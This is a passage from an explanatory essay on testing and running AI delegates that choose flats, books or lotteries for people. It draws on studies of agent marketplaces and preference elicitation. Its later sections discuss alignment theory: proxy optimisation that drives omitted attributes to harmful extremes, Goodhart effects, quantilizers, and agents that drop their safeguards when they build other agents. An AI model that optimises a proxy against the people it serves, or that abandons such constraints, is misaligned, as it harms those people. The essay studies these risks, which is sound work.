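| "B is $1,700 with a 15-minute commute. What rent would make a flat with a 50-minute commute just as good?" | $1,300 | $11.40 a month | 0.64 |
| "Would you rather have A, at $1,200 and 50 minutes, or B?" | B | More than $14.30 a month | Below 0.58 |
| "What commute would make a $1,700 flat just as good as A?" | 20 minutes | $16.70 a month | 0.55 |

In her first answer, she values 35 minutes at $400, but she then gives up $500 for the same 35 minutes. One contradiction like this could easily be a slip. In the noisy rationality model with β = 10 and a rent weight of 0.64, she would pick B by mistake about 35% of the time. If her slips were independent, she would mistakenly favour the short commute in three pairs as close as this one only about 4% of the time.

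The answer in minutes shows that the problem is probably in her matching answers, because she gave more weight to whichever she was adjusting, the rent or the commute. Huber and colleagues found the same tendency in their business students. If both matching answers had put the rent weight near 0.64, her choice of B would have been the answer to question.

The delegate should then read the conflicting answers back to her and ask which she would change. It shouldn't average them first, because she may have pictured a crowded train in one question and a seat in the other. If she stands by all of them, it should record her rent weight as somewhere between 0.55 and 0.64. If her minimum standard is the $1,350 flat with a 40-minute commute, only B meets it at a weight of 0.55, and only A at 0.64. So before the interview ends, the delegate should ask, "If A were the only offer this week, should I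 sign?"

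## Testing whether a delegate chooses as the person would

The flat hunter's answers can be consistent with one another and still lead the delegate to sign for the wrong flat. To check for this, someone has to compare its decisions with hers on flats that never came up in the interview. The delegate could take twenty of last year's listings, record what it would do with each, and then ask her what she would do. It should not show her its decisions until she has finished, because she may otherwise go along with them.

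There are several ways to score such a test, and a delegate can do well on one and badly on another.

### Comparing rankings

Suppose she ranks five flats, and the delegate ranks the same five from its notes. Five flats make ten pairs, and pairwise agreement is the share of those pairs that both put in the same order. Kendall's tau, a common measure of rank correlation, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With no ties and an agreement of p,

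τ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A coin would get about 50% of the pairs right, which is a tau of 0. Spearman's rank correlation depends on how far each flat has moved. If there are n flats and the two rankings of a flat differ by d places,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

The three delegates below each get eight of the ten pairs right. The numbers are the flat hunter's own ranks, so a perfect delegate would list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

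| Delegate's order | Pairwise agreement | Kendall's tau | Spearman's correlation | Where she ranks its favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 | Second |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | First |
| 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | Third |

The delegates in the last two rows have identical scores. But if all five flats are open on the same day, one delegate signs for her favourite and the other for her third choice.

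Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) used pairwise agreement to measure how much an AI delegate learns from a five-minute interview. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude about what they like to read. Claude-powered agents then traded the books for them. Participants also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings matched theirs on 61% of pairs, a tau of 0.22. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

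To see what 61% is worth, imagine offering an agent two of the ten books at random and letting it take one. Give the reader's favourite a rank of 10 and the least liked book a rank of 1. A random pick has an average rank of 5.5. The better of two random books averages 7.33, and the worse one 3.67. If the agent finds the better book 61% of the time, however far apart the two are, its picks average

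0.61 × 7.33 + 0.39 × 3.67 = 5.9

That is 22% of the way from a random pick to a perfect one, the same figure as tau. The agent would do a little better if it mostly confused books that the reader likes about equally. If we applied the noisy rationality formula to the difference in rank and kept overall agreement at 61%, its picks would average about 6.0.

Ten books are also too few to show whether one agent has learned its reader's preferences. Agreement between a random ranking of ten books and the reader's own has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so many random rankings would reach 61%. An average of 61% over many people is much harder to reach by chance. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French news report, reports 201 participants, and with that many rankings, chance would move the average by only about one point.

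### When she disagrees with herself

If the same reader ranked the ten books again next month, she would probably change the order of some pairs. A delegate can't be blamed for failing to predict those changes, so a fair test has to allow for them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that her two rankings agree on 82% of pairs. Suppose also that she has a stable order underneath, and that each ranking departs from it through independent errors. If each ranking puts a pair in the stable order with probability q, the two rankings agree when both are right or both are wrong:

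q² + (1 − q)² = 0.82, so q = 0.9

Even a delegate that knew her stable order perfectly would therefore appear to be right only 90% of the time. If a is the delegate's agreement with the stable order, the measured 61% satisfies

0.61 = 0.9·a + 0.1·(1 − a), so a ≈ 0.64

So her inconsistency explains only about three of the 39 missing points. The correction relies on the errors being independent. If she remembers her first ranking and repeats it, the 82% is too high and the correction should be larger. Where she has no stable preference, as between the quiet flat and the lively one, there may be no true preference to correct towards.

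The delegate's 61% agreement with her is 74% of her 82% agreement with herself. Choosing at random would get 50% of the pairs right, which is already 61% of her self-agreement, so ratios of this kind need to be compared with the score of a delegate that has no information about her.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested how well a language model could answer survey questions as a particular person. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and the model then used the transcript to answer as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes, the model matched the person's answers about 69% of the time. Participants matched their own answers about 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the ratio of the model's accuracy to their own consistency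 was 0.85. A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political leaning reached a ratio of 0.71. The interview therefore raised the ratio by 0.14, a real gain but much smaller than the 0.85 alone might suggest.

Most of that gain remained when the researchers removed four-fifths of each transcript, though the ratio fell to 0.79. This is encouraging for short interviews. But in economic games, where people decide how to share money or whom to trust with it, the interviews had no clear advantage over the demographic facts.

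Later tests of similar simulations were less favourable. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of survey participants from their answers to some 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies. The correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2. The twins were built from questionnaires rather than interviews, so this isn't a direct test of Park's method, but it shows why a high share of right answers is little evidence that a delegate knows the individual. If nine out of ten people would take the cheaper of two similar flats, a delegate that always predicts "the cheaper one" is right 90% of the time, yet its predictions have no correlation with the differences between people.

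### Showing choices or stating preferences

A delegate's match rate is the share of a person's new choices that it predicts correctly. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, used match rate to compare two ways people can inform an AI delegate, by showing it their past choices or by writing it instructions.

Ellis and Huang's 267 participants, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote a prompt describing how an AI agent should choose lotteries for them. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their 13 choices while writing. Next they decided whether the agent should get the choices or the prompt, and finally they made 13 new choices of their own. Ellis and Huang didn't tell them that these new choices would serve as the benchmark, because people might then have chosen what they thought the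 AI would choose. A random draw decided whether a participant's bonus depended on their own new choices or on an agent's, which gave everyone a reason to write a good prompt.

| What the delegate had to go on | Match rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
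| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

The delegates were instances of Claude Opus 4.5. The three-point advantage of choices over prompts is statistically reliable but small, about one extra correct prediction in every 33. At least as important, a delegate that knew nothing about the person was correct 65% of the time, so the prompt added six points and the 13 choices added nine.

Match rates also depend heavily on the questions. Two of the 13 new pairs were easy, for instance because one lottery was better in every respect, and the delegates predicted those correctly 99% of the time with choices and 95% with prompts. For pairs with no obvious answer, the rates were 69% and 66%. Adding more easy pairs would raise a delegate's overall score. So the match rates of 74% for lotteries and 61% for books don't show that Claude understands people's taste in lotteries better, because most people agree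 that a better chance of more money is good and there is no such agreement about novels.

Two choices worked as well as the written prompt if they came from the harder pairs. This supports asking the flat hunter about close calls such as A against B, since nearly everyone would answer an easy pair the same way. Further choices helped less and less. Ellis and Huang also fitted a conventional utility function with random errors to each person's choices. It predicted 75% of the new ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 74% Claude predicted using the same 13 choices.

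The participants' prompts did worse mainly because they left things out. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's. People wrote "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, and Claude wrote "expected" and "value" about seven times as often as they did. Claude had only the choices to work from, so its 73% shows that a text can convey nearly everything the choices reveal. People had the same choices in front of them but didn't manage to put this into words. AI-written prompts aren't always better than people's own, though. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the prompts it wrote reached only 71%, no better than the participants' prompts. The same model reached 74% with the prompts Claude had written.

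Prompts did worst relative to choices for people who broke the rules of expected utility. For example, someone may prefer a certain $20 to an 80% chance of $30, but prefer a 20% chance of $30 to a 25% chance of $20. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose the same prize both times. Each person had four opportunities to show such a reversal, in either direction. Among the quarter of people who showed none, choices and prompts did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the prompt and 2.6 points for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences that they can act on but not describe. Some may just have chosen carelessly, which would make them hard to predict from either source but wouldn't easily explain why the match rate fell more for the prompt.

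Claude made different predictions on a quarter of the questions depending on whether it was given the person's choices or the prompt. When given both, it sided with the prompt in 67% of these conflicts, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own. The overall match rates imply that the prediction from choices was right in about 57% of Claude's conflicts, so Claude favored the slightly less reliable source.

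Participants were poor judges of which source suited them. Excluding ties, 56% chose the delegate that turned out to match them better, which isn't significantly more than half. They mostly followed their beliefs, with 82% choosing a delegate they expected to do at least as well as the other. Those who preferred their own prompt thought it was the better guide, but on average it was worse.

This result probably makes people look more ignorant than they are. The two delegates disagreed on only about three of each person's 13 questions, so the label "better" often depended on one or two questions. Suppose someone's choices are the better guide and prevail in 70% of such disagreements. With three disagreements, the prompt would still come out ahead 22% of the time, and a participant who had rightly trusted the choices would count as mistaken. For the same reason, although choices worked better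 for 46% of people and prompts for 28%, some of those people would switch groups if they took the test again.

Findings about lotteries also may not apply to flats. A lottery has only prizes and odds, so 13 choices cover most of what can matter about it. The flat hunter could choose between 13 pairs of flats without revealing that she has a dog, which she could mention in a sentence. A written prompt also differs from an interview, where the delegate can ask about what she left out.

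The flat hunter will already have stated a weight, so it makes sense to compare it with the one her decisions imply. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence about AI systems in the PRISM dataset (2024). They asked 1,500 people from 75 countries how much they valued qualities such as factuality and fluency in an AI's answers. The same people then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models, scored competing answers, and rated how much each quality had mattered to the choice they had just made. These later ratings can differ from the earlier statements for good reasons. For example, a person who cares most about accuracy has to choose by other qualities when every answer is accurate. If the flat hunter gives rent a weight of 0.6 but her decisions on the test listings imply 0.5, the delegate should first check whether the rents in those listings differed enough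 to affect her choices.

### The cost of a mistake

A match rate counts every wrong prediction equally. The value lost through a mistake is the utility of the best option available minus the utility of the option the delegate took:

value lost = U(her best option) − U(the delegate's choice)

Suppose her rent weight is 0.6, so A, B and C are worth 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52 to her. A delegate that wrongly uses equal weights ranks B first and ties A with C, so it gets only one of the three pairs right, B against C. But if all three flats are open at once, it signs for B, and she loses only 0.02, or about $33 a month. If the delegate instead sets the weight on quiet at 0.6 when it should be 0.4, it gets only one pair wrong, D against E, but she loses 0.14.

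Value lost also puts the agents' 61% in Project Swap in a somewhat better light. Suppose a reader's utilities and the agent's estimates vary together along a bell curve, as marks in two school subjects roughly do. A tau of 0.22 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of

r = sin(π × 0.22 / 2) ≈ 0.34

Under this assumption, the agent's favourite book brings the reader, on average, 34% of the gain over a random book that her own favourite would bring, however many books are on offer. The figure in ranks was 22% because in that calculation the agent was as likely to confuse her favourite with her least favourite as with her second choice.

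This measure is weak because it needs her true utilities. If they come from the interview, the delegate's choices are checked against the same estimates that produced them. The measure would then show no loss from signing for B, because B is the best of the three under the delegate's own equal weights. The test needs a separate set of answers, ideally collected by someone else.

### Wrong acceptances and wrong refusals

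A delegate can agree with the person about which flat in every pair is better and still wrongly accept or refuse all of them, because a ranking doesn't show which flats meet her minimum standard.

If a delegate has to accept or refuse, the test should count wrong acceptances and wrong refusals separately, because the share of right decisions doesn't distinguish between them. A wrong acceptance is a flat that the delegate would sign for and she would refuse. A wrong refusal is a flat that the delegate would refuse and she would accept. Suppose 100 flats come up over a season, and she would accept 20 of them.

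| Delegate | Flats it would accept | Wrong acceptances | Wrong refusals | Right decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% |
| Lenient | 30 | 15 | 5 | 80% |
| Strict | 10 | 2 | 12 | 86% |

A delegate that never signs for anything gets 80% of its decisions right and leaves her without a home. The lenient delegate has the same score, but she would refuse half the flats it would accept. Since it signs for the first flat that passes, and the flats arrive in random order, she has an even chance of ending up in a flat she would refuse. With the strict delegate the chance is one in five, but it goes through ten offers on average before it signs, compared with about three for the lenient one and five for a perfect one. Whether the extra wait is worth it depends on how much she is paying for the hotel.

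In ordinary use, she discovers only one of these errors. She moves into the flat the delegate accepted and soon notices if it falls below her minimum standard. But she never sees the flats it refused, so she can't tell whether the delegate's standard is too high or the market is bad. A test therefore has to include listings the delegate would turn down.

The result also depends on the mix of listings in the test. Flats far from her bar are easy to judge, like the easy lotteries, so a test full of them makes any delegate look good. Flats near the bar show much more precisely where the delegate has placed it, but the delegate will get more of them wrong, and she will contradict her own answers more often if she takes the test twice.

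### What happened in two markets

In Anthropic's Project Deal, the 69 participants told Claude both an asking price and the lowest price they would take for each item. The lowest price was something like a minimum standard, set in dollars. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items.

Some participants also told their agents how to behave. One wanted to seem nice to colleagues, and another said to negotiate hard and open with very low offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, the difference shrank to around $1 and was no longer significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Instructions about price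 apparently mattered more than instructions about manner, although with 69 participants the study could have missed a modest effect of manner.

In 2025, the economists Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra found instead that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. Anthropic acknowledges that this is in some tension with its own result. Ellis and Huang cite the same work as evidence that people differ a lot in their ability to state their preferences, and that these differences affect the outcomes they get. If so, an average from any of these experiments may be a poor guide to how well the flat hunter's delegate understands her.

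A delegate can rank goods as a person would and still buy something he wouldn't. In Anthropic's marketplace test, an agent bought a participant the same snowboard he already owned. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* quotes Anthropic as saying that the agent acted on an offhand mention of an interest in skiing. If the participant had ranked the goods on sale by how much he liked them, that snowboard might well have come near the top, and the agent's pairwise agreement would have been excellent. But a second identical board is worth much less than the first, and the agent hadn't learned that he had one. Only asking whether he would buy it would have exposed the mistake.

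In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, which let it separate what the agents knew from how well they bargained. It concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their participants. This fits Su and Liu's finding that most wrong predictions from hour-long interviews concerned things the transcript didn't contain. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report, mentions the study's suggestion to test whether an agent has understood its client.

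The instructions also affected which books the agents would settle for. According to Clubic, Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone went home with a book. The agents with the extra instruction accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. In effect, the experimenters' extra instruction lowered the agents' minimum standard, although the readers' tastes were the same either way. For the flat hunter, an instruction like "be reasonable with landlords" could lower her agent's standard without her noticing.

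Clubic also reports that making an agent ruthless added 0.02 to its owner's score, and running it on Claude Opus instead of the smaller Claude Haiku added 0.12. But the score came from Claude's own ranking of the books, so an agent that wrongly believed its reader loved westerns would get full marks for bringing home a western. These figures therefore measure how well the agent bargained, not how closely it followed the reader's preferences. If the score rises in proportion to a book's rank, and the agent's ranking has a correlation of about 0.34 with the reader's, the 0.12 gain would be only about 0.04 when scored by the reader's own ranking.

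### Why satisfied clients prove little

Asking people whether they are happy with what their delegate did is much easier than testing whether it chose as they would, but their answers can miss differences in how they were represented. Participants in Project Deal were broadly satisfied with how their agents had represented them, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, but their ratings barely changed with a difference that Anthropic had deliberately created.

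In two of the project's four parallel markets, each participant's agent was equally likely to run on Haiku or on Opus, then Anthropic's most advanced model. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. But participants rated the deals about equally fair, averaging 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides. Satisfaction was 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could be due to chance.

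The survey showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets, so they had the information to compare the results. It asked them to rank those results without revealing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Those numbers are too small to settle whether people could tell the difference. Participants may also have cared more about which things they got than about saving $2.45, in which case their ratings reasonably reflected something other than price.

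A rating also leaves out deals that never happened. The flat hunter can be delighted with a flat worth 0.60 to her even though the delegate refused one worth 0.75. She may also come to like the flat she has. The shoppers and students who defended a jam or a photograph they hadn't chosen were sincere, and she has more reason than they did to find good points in the result, because she has gone to the effort of moving in.

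She may also be right to be pleased with a delegate that has steered her. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that the analysts working with AI in Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's experiment were faster and made fewer serious mistakes, so those who mostly sided with their AI agent had good reason to like it.

Dissatisfaction is more informative than satisfaction. If she hates the flat, the delegate has probably made a mistake, or she has mispredicted what she would enjoy. The delegate can learn something from a contented client by asking her to compare alternatives. For instance, it can describe the flat it wants to sign for and two it would refuse, in random order and without saying which is which, then ask her to rank the three and say which she would accept. If she ranks one of the refused flats first, her general satisfaction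 with the service is not a good reason to believe that the delegate chooses as she would.

### A test for the flat hunter

A practical test might use twenty of last year's listings, about half of them close to the delegate's estimate of her minimum standard. For each one, she says whether she would sign, given how long her present lease has to run. A few days later she answers five of them again, mixed in with others, to give a rough idea of how consistent she is. The delegate answers the same twenty from its notes, and so does a second copy that knows only what a typical client wants. If the delegate matches her answers more often than the copy does, the difference is what the interview contributed.

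Twenty listings are too few to measure a match rate precisely. If the delegate agrees with her on 17 of them, its true rate on similar flats could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The disagreements are more useful than the score. Suppose there are four, and in all four the delegate would have signed and she would have refused. If errors in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way only one time in eight, so the delegate's bar is probably too low. If two are wrong acceptances and two are wrong refusals, moving the bar to fix one kind of error could cause more of the other, and the delegate should look for something that sets the four flats apart. For example, the two she refused may both be on the ground floor, and nobody had asked her about ground-floor flats.

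## Acting on an uncertain utility and an uncertain bar

A delegate that disagreed with the flat hunter on four of twenty test listings still has to sign for a flat. Its estimates of utility and of her bar both contain errors. Suppose the errors in utility follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, so that about two-thirds of the estimates are within 0.10 of the truth. Even if these errors average out to zero over all the flats in the city, the estimates for the flats the delegate signs for will tend to be too high, because it picks flats with high estimates.

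### The best-looking flat

Imagine that ten flats are open on the same day and that each is truly worth 0.50 to her. The estimates scatter around 0.50, and on average the highest of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the middle:

0.50 + 1.54 × 0.10 ≈ 0.65

The delegate signs for a flat with an estimated worth of 0.65, but its true worth to her is 0.50. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It happens even if each estimate, taken alone, is as likely to be too low as too high, and it grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options and about two for thirty.

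The effect is smaller when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their own figures for this case, which had made it shrink too fast. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the chooser finds the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22. At a rent weight of 0.6, flats A, B and C are only 0.02 apart, or a fifth of a standard deviation. The delegate would then pick A just 42% of the time and overrate its pick by about 0.08. (This assumes separate errors for each flat. If the delegate has the rent weight too high, it overrates A and underrates B together.)

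Overrating the winner can lead a delegate to accept a flat she would refuse. If her bar is 0.55, she would refuse all ten flats, but there is a 97.5% chance that at least one estimate reaches the bar. The error would do no harm if she had to take one of the flats, since they are all equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same bias in randomised experiments, finds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to choose well or to know how good the chosen option is, and a delegate with a bar needs to do both.

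*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that if no estimate is off by more than ε, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2ε worse than the best one. By similar reasoning, a flat that passes a correctly placed bar b is worth at least b − ε. With errors of at most 0.05, the delegate would never sign for anything below 0.50. But twenty test listings can't establish a limit on the errors. As the paper points out, errors that look small on tested cases may be much larger on the options that a search for high scores turns up.

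### What the interview never mentioned

Some of those larger errors come from features that nobody brought up. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a utility function that includes only some of them. The robot keeps increasing that utility within the limits of what is feasible. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot could trade any remaining amount for a little more of something it was told to improve.

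That alone needn't be a disaster, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that there is no limit to how badly off the person can end up if two further conditions hold. The first is roughly that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage. In their example, a recommender system's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the system optimises, overall utility eventually drops below where it started.

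The flat hunter's delegate can't rebuild flats, but landlords and the market have already made similar trades, so a cheap flat near the office often has some other drawback. Suppose she cares equally about rent, commute and quiet, but the interview covered only rent and commute. Suppose also that the market offers every combination of scores on the three whose squares add up to 1.

| How the delegate chooses | Rent value | Commute value | Quiet value | Total |
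| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows about all three | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| Maximises rent and commute | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Stops at 0.6 for each | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 1.73 |

The delegate that stops early does almost as well as the one that knows everything. But its instructions allow it to choose the flat in the second row, which also scores at least 0.6 on rent and on commute.

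Her losses are bounded, unlike those in the theorem, because she can do no worse than the worst flat on the market. Choosing on rent might even get her a quieter flat, since a well-run building may be both cheaper and quieter than its neighbours.

Later work shows how much depends on such relationships. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the simplest harmless case is an estimate that is too high by the same amount for every option, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines a range of cases, from one where the true goal rises to its maximum as the proxy increases to one where it falls to its minimum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that independent errors without extreme outliers don't cause true value to fall under heavy optimisation, but errors that depend on true value can. For example, if a delegate judges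 outstanding flats precisely and ordinary ones badly, its very highest estimates will all belong to ordinary flats.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent for a fixed objective to be safe. They derive a minimum number of bits, which grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the agent needs to know about more alternatives. For example, if an arbitrary goal yields a value of 0.01, the safety threshold is 0.5 and a capable agent has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any given outcome, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits. A ten-minute interview contains perhaps ten thousand. But the theorem treats the values of different outcomes as unrelated, or at best lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, whereas the flat hunter's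 opinion of one flat is good evidence of her opinion of the next. The theorem's agent can also pursue far more unusual outcomes than signing a lease.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation becomes safe again if the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it was. A delegate can approximate this, as a human agent would without thinking, by treating an ordinary flat as the default and holding back whenever a listing is unusual in a way she never discussed, such as having no windows in the bedroom. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that people fill the gaps in their instructions with their community's norms, and that AI systems will need the technical means to do the same.

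### Is stopping at the bar safer?

The table suggests that a delegate should look for a good-enough flat rather than the best one. The optimiser's curse partly supports this. If every flat is worth 0.50, the ones that pass a bar of 0.55 have an average estimate of 0.61, however many flats the delegate looks at. But the highest estimate among ten flats averages 0.65, and among thirty about 0.70.

A stronger argument concerns rare, hidden disasters. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top share q of the options that some safe default would produce. MIRI, the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, gives the example in its announcement, *New paper* (2015), of an agent that makes money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. *When to use quantilization* summarises Taylor's results. A quantilizer's hidden losses are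 on average at most 1/q times the default's, and no other strategy with as good a guarantee scores higher on the stated utility.

Suppose one of a hundred listings is a fraud, and it looks better than the rest because the fraudster invented the rent and the location. A delegate that takes the best listing will choose the fraud every time. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top twenty, will choose it one time in twenty. If the listings arrive in random order and twenty of them pass her bar, a delegate that signs for the first one to pass is also a quantilizer, with the same odds of choosing the fraud.

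This protection comes from the random order, and the delegate can easily lose it. Fraudulent listings may reappear every day, which would make the delegate more likely to pick one. A delegate that writes to landlords, haggles or sorts the listings by score is no longer taking flats as they come. The delegate may also hand the search to another agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. If the delegate asks a property website's own agent for "a flat worth at least 0.55", it may well get the one at the top of the list.

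A standard of "at least this good" also lets through the most extreme options. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* describes the SatisfIA project, which therefore designs agents that never maximise a function of the state of the world. They receive a goal as a constraint, work out which actions could still meet it, and choose among those by general safety criteria, such as how much they would change the world. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several measures at once. A target that only has to be met on average wouldn't suit the flat hunter, because a coin toss between a flat worth 0.25 and one worth 0.85 averages 0.55 but could leave her with the worse flat. She also wouldn't want a delegate to refuse a flat because it was too good. But a listing that scores far above the rest is worth checking,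 because fraud or a hidden defect is among the likelier explanations.

Some researchers think an agent gives up too much by holding back. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect the benefits of quantilizers or agents that stop at a threshold to justify their drawbacks, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how to stop optimising before the true reward starts to fall, but notes that stopping early can lose true reward too. For the flats, the loss is small. With A, B and C all open and a bar of 0.50, a random pick is worth 0.54 on average and the best is worth 0.56. With noise of 0.10, the delegate would rarely get the full 0.02 difference anyway.

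The case for quantilizing also assumes that the hidden part of an option's value can only be a loss, and possibly a huge one. *When to use quantilization* shows that taking the best option has its own guarantee if there is a known limit to how bad the hidden part can be. Most disappointments with a flat, such as a noisy boiler, are limited in this way. So it makes sense for the delegate to screen for disasters first and then take the best flat if several are open.

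None of this helps when the weights are wrong, because the delegate measures the bar with the same faulty utility. If the delegate overrates every flat by 0.05, including the $1,350 flat with a 40-minute commute that marks her bar, the error cancels, but an error in the weights doesn't. With the delegate's rent weight of 0.6, A passes and B fails. If her real weight is 0.5, the bar flat is worth 0.525, A 0.50 and B 0.60, so the delegate has accepted a flat below her bar and refused one above it. The comparison is most reliable for flats that resemble the one she used to set the bar.

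### How much margin to leave

As a precaution, the delegate can require an estimate above the bar. With noise of 0.10, requiring an estimate of at least about 0.68 means that a flat exactly at her bar of 0.55 passes only 10% of the time.

| True utility | Passes if the estimate must be 0.55 | Passes if the estimate must be 0.68 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 31% | 4% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.65 | 84% | 38% |
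| 0.75 | 98% | 76% |

The margin excludes nearly all the flats that are slightly below the bar, but also most of those that are comfortably above it. If the bar is also uncertain, with an independent error of 0.05, the delegate needs 0.69 for the same protection.

Smith and Winkler recommend a different correction, which is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the delegate would expect of a flat before looking at it. If flats on this market are worth m on average to someone like her, with a standard deviation of s, then

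revised estimate = m + k × (estimate − m), where k = s² / (s² + noise²)

With m = 0.45 and s = 0.10, k is one half, so the delegate halves the distance between each estimate and 0.45. An estimate of 0.65 shrinks to 0.55 and just passes. On this market, the three rules compare as follows:

| Lowest estimate the delegate accepts | Share of flats that pass | Share of those truly at or above her bar | Average true utility of those that pass | Average number of offers until one passes |
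| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 (no correction) | 24% | 45% | 0.54 | 4 |
| 0.65 (shrinking) | 8% | 66% | 0.58 | 13 |
| 0.68 (fixed margin) | 5% | 72% | 0.59 | 19 |

Without a correction, more than half of the flats that pass are below her bar. The fixed margin is slightly stricter than shrinking here, and it makes her wait 50% longer.

Shrinking has the advantage of adjusting to how much the delegate knows about each flat. Suppose one flat is in a building like her last one, with an estimate of 0.60 and noise of 0.05, and another is a converted boat, with an estimate of 0.64 and noise of 0.15. The revised estimates are 0.57 and 0.51, so the flat now ranks first and the boat falls below her bar. When the noise is the same for every option, shrinking doesn't change the ranking, as one commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* pointed out.

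Other commenters asked where the prior would come from, which is a fair worry. If the average flat is worth 0.50 to her instead of 0.45, the delegate needs an estimate of only 0.60, and if the average flat is worth 0.40, the delegate needs 0.70. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that one Bayesian shrinkage method reduced bias more than its rivals at Meta Platforms, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But Meta runs many experiments, whereas a delegate would have to estimate the prior from last year's listings and a few earlier clients.

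Noise should also affect the bar if the bar reflects what she can expect from further searching. A delegate that can't reliably recognise a good flat gains less from seeing more offers, so its bar should be lower. In this market, with no deadline, a penalty for waiting that justifies a bar of 0.55 for a perfect judge justifies only 0.51 for this delegate. After shrinking, an estimate of 0.56 reaches 0.51, so almost the whole margin disappears. If the bar instead stands for something fixed, such as an offer to renew her lease on a flat worth 0.55, it stays at 0.55 and the delegate should require an estimate of 0.65. The delegate therefore needs to know what her bar is based on before it adds a margin.

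A large margin also weakens the protection against hidden disasters. The chance of signing for a fraud is at most about 4 times the share of frauds on the market when 24% of flats pass, but it can be up to 19 times that share when only 5% pass. If one listing in 200 is a fraud, the risk could rise from 2% to 10%. A delegate that raises its demands should therefore check more carefully that the landlord owns the flat.

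### When to ask her again

Often the delegate can do better than any margin by sending her a message. It should ask when

expected gain from her answer − expected loss from the delay > cost of interrupting her

The interview's last consistency check left her rent weight between 0.55 and 0.64. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume it is either 0.55 or 0.64, with equal probability. Flats A and B are both open today, and the bar is again the $1,350 flat with a 40-minute commute.

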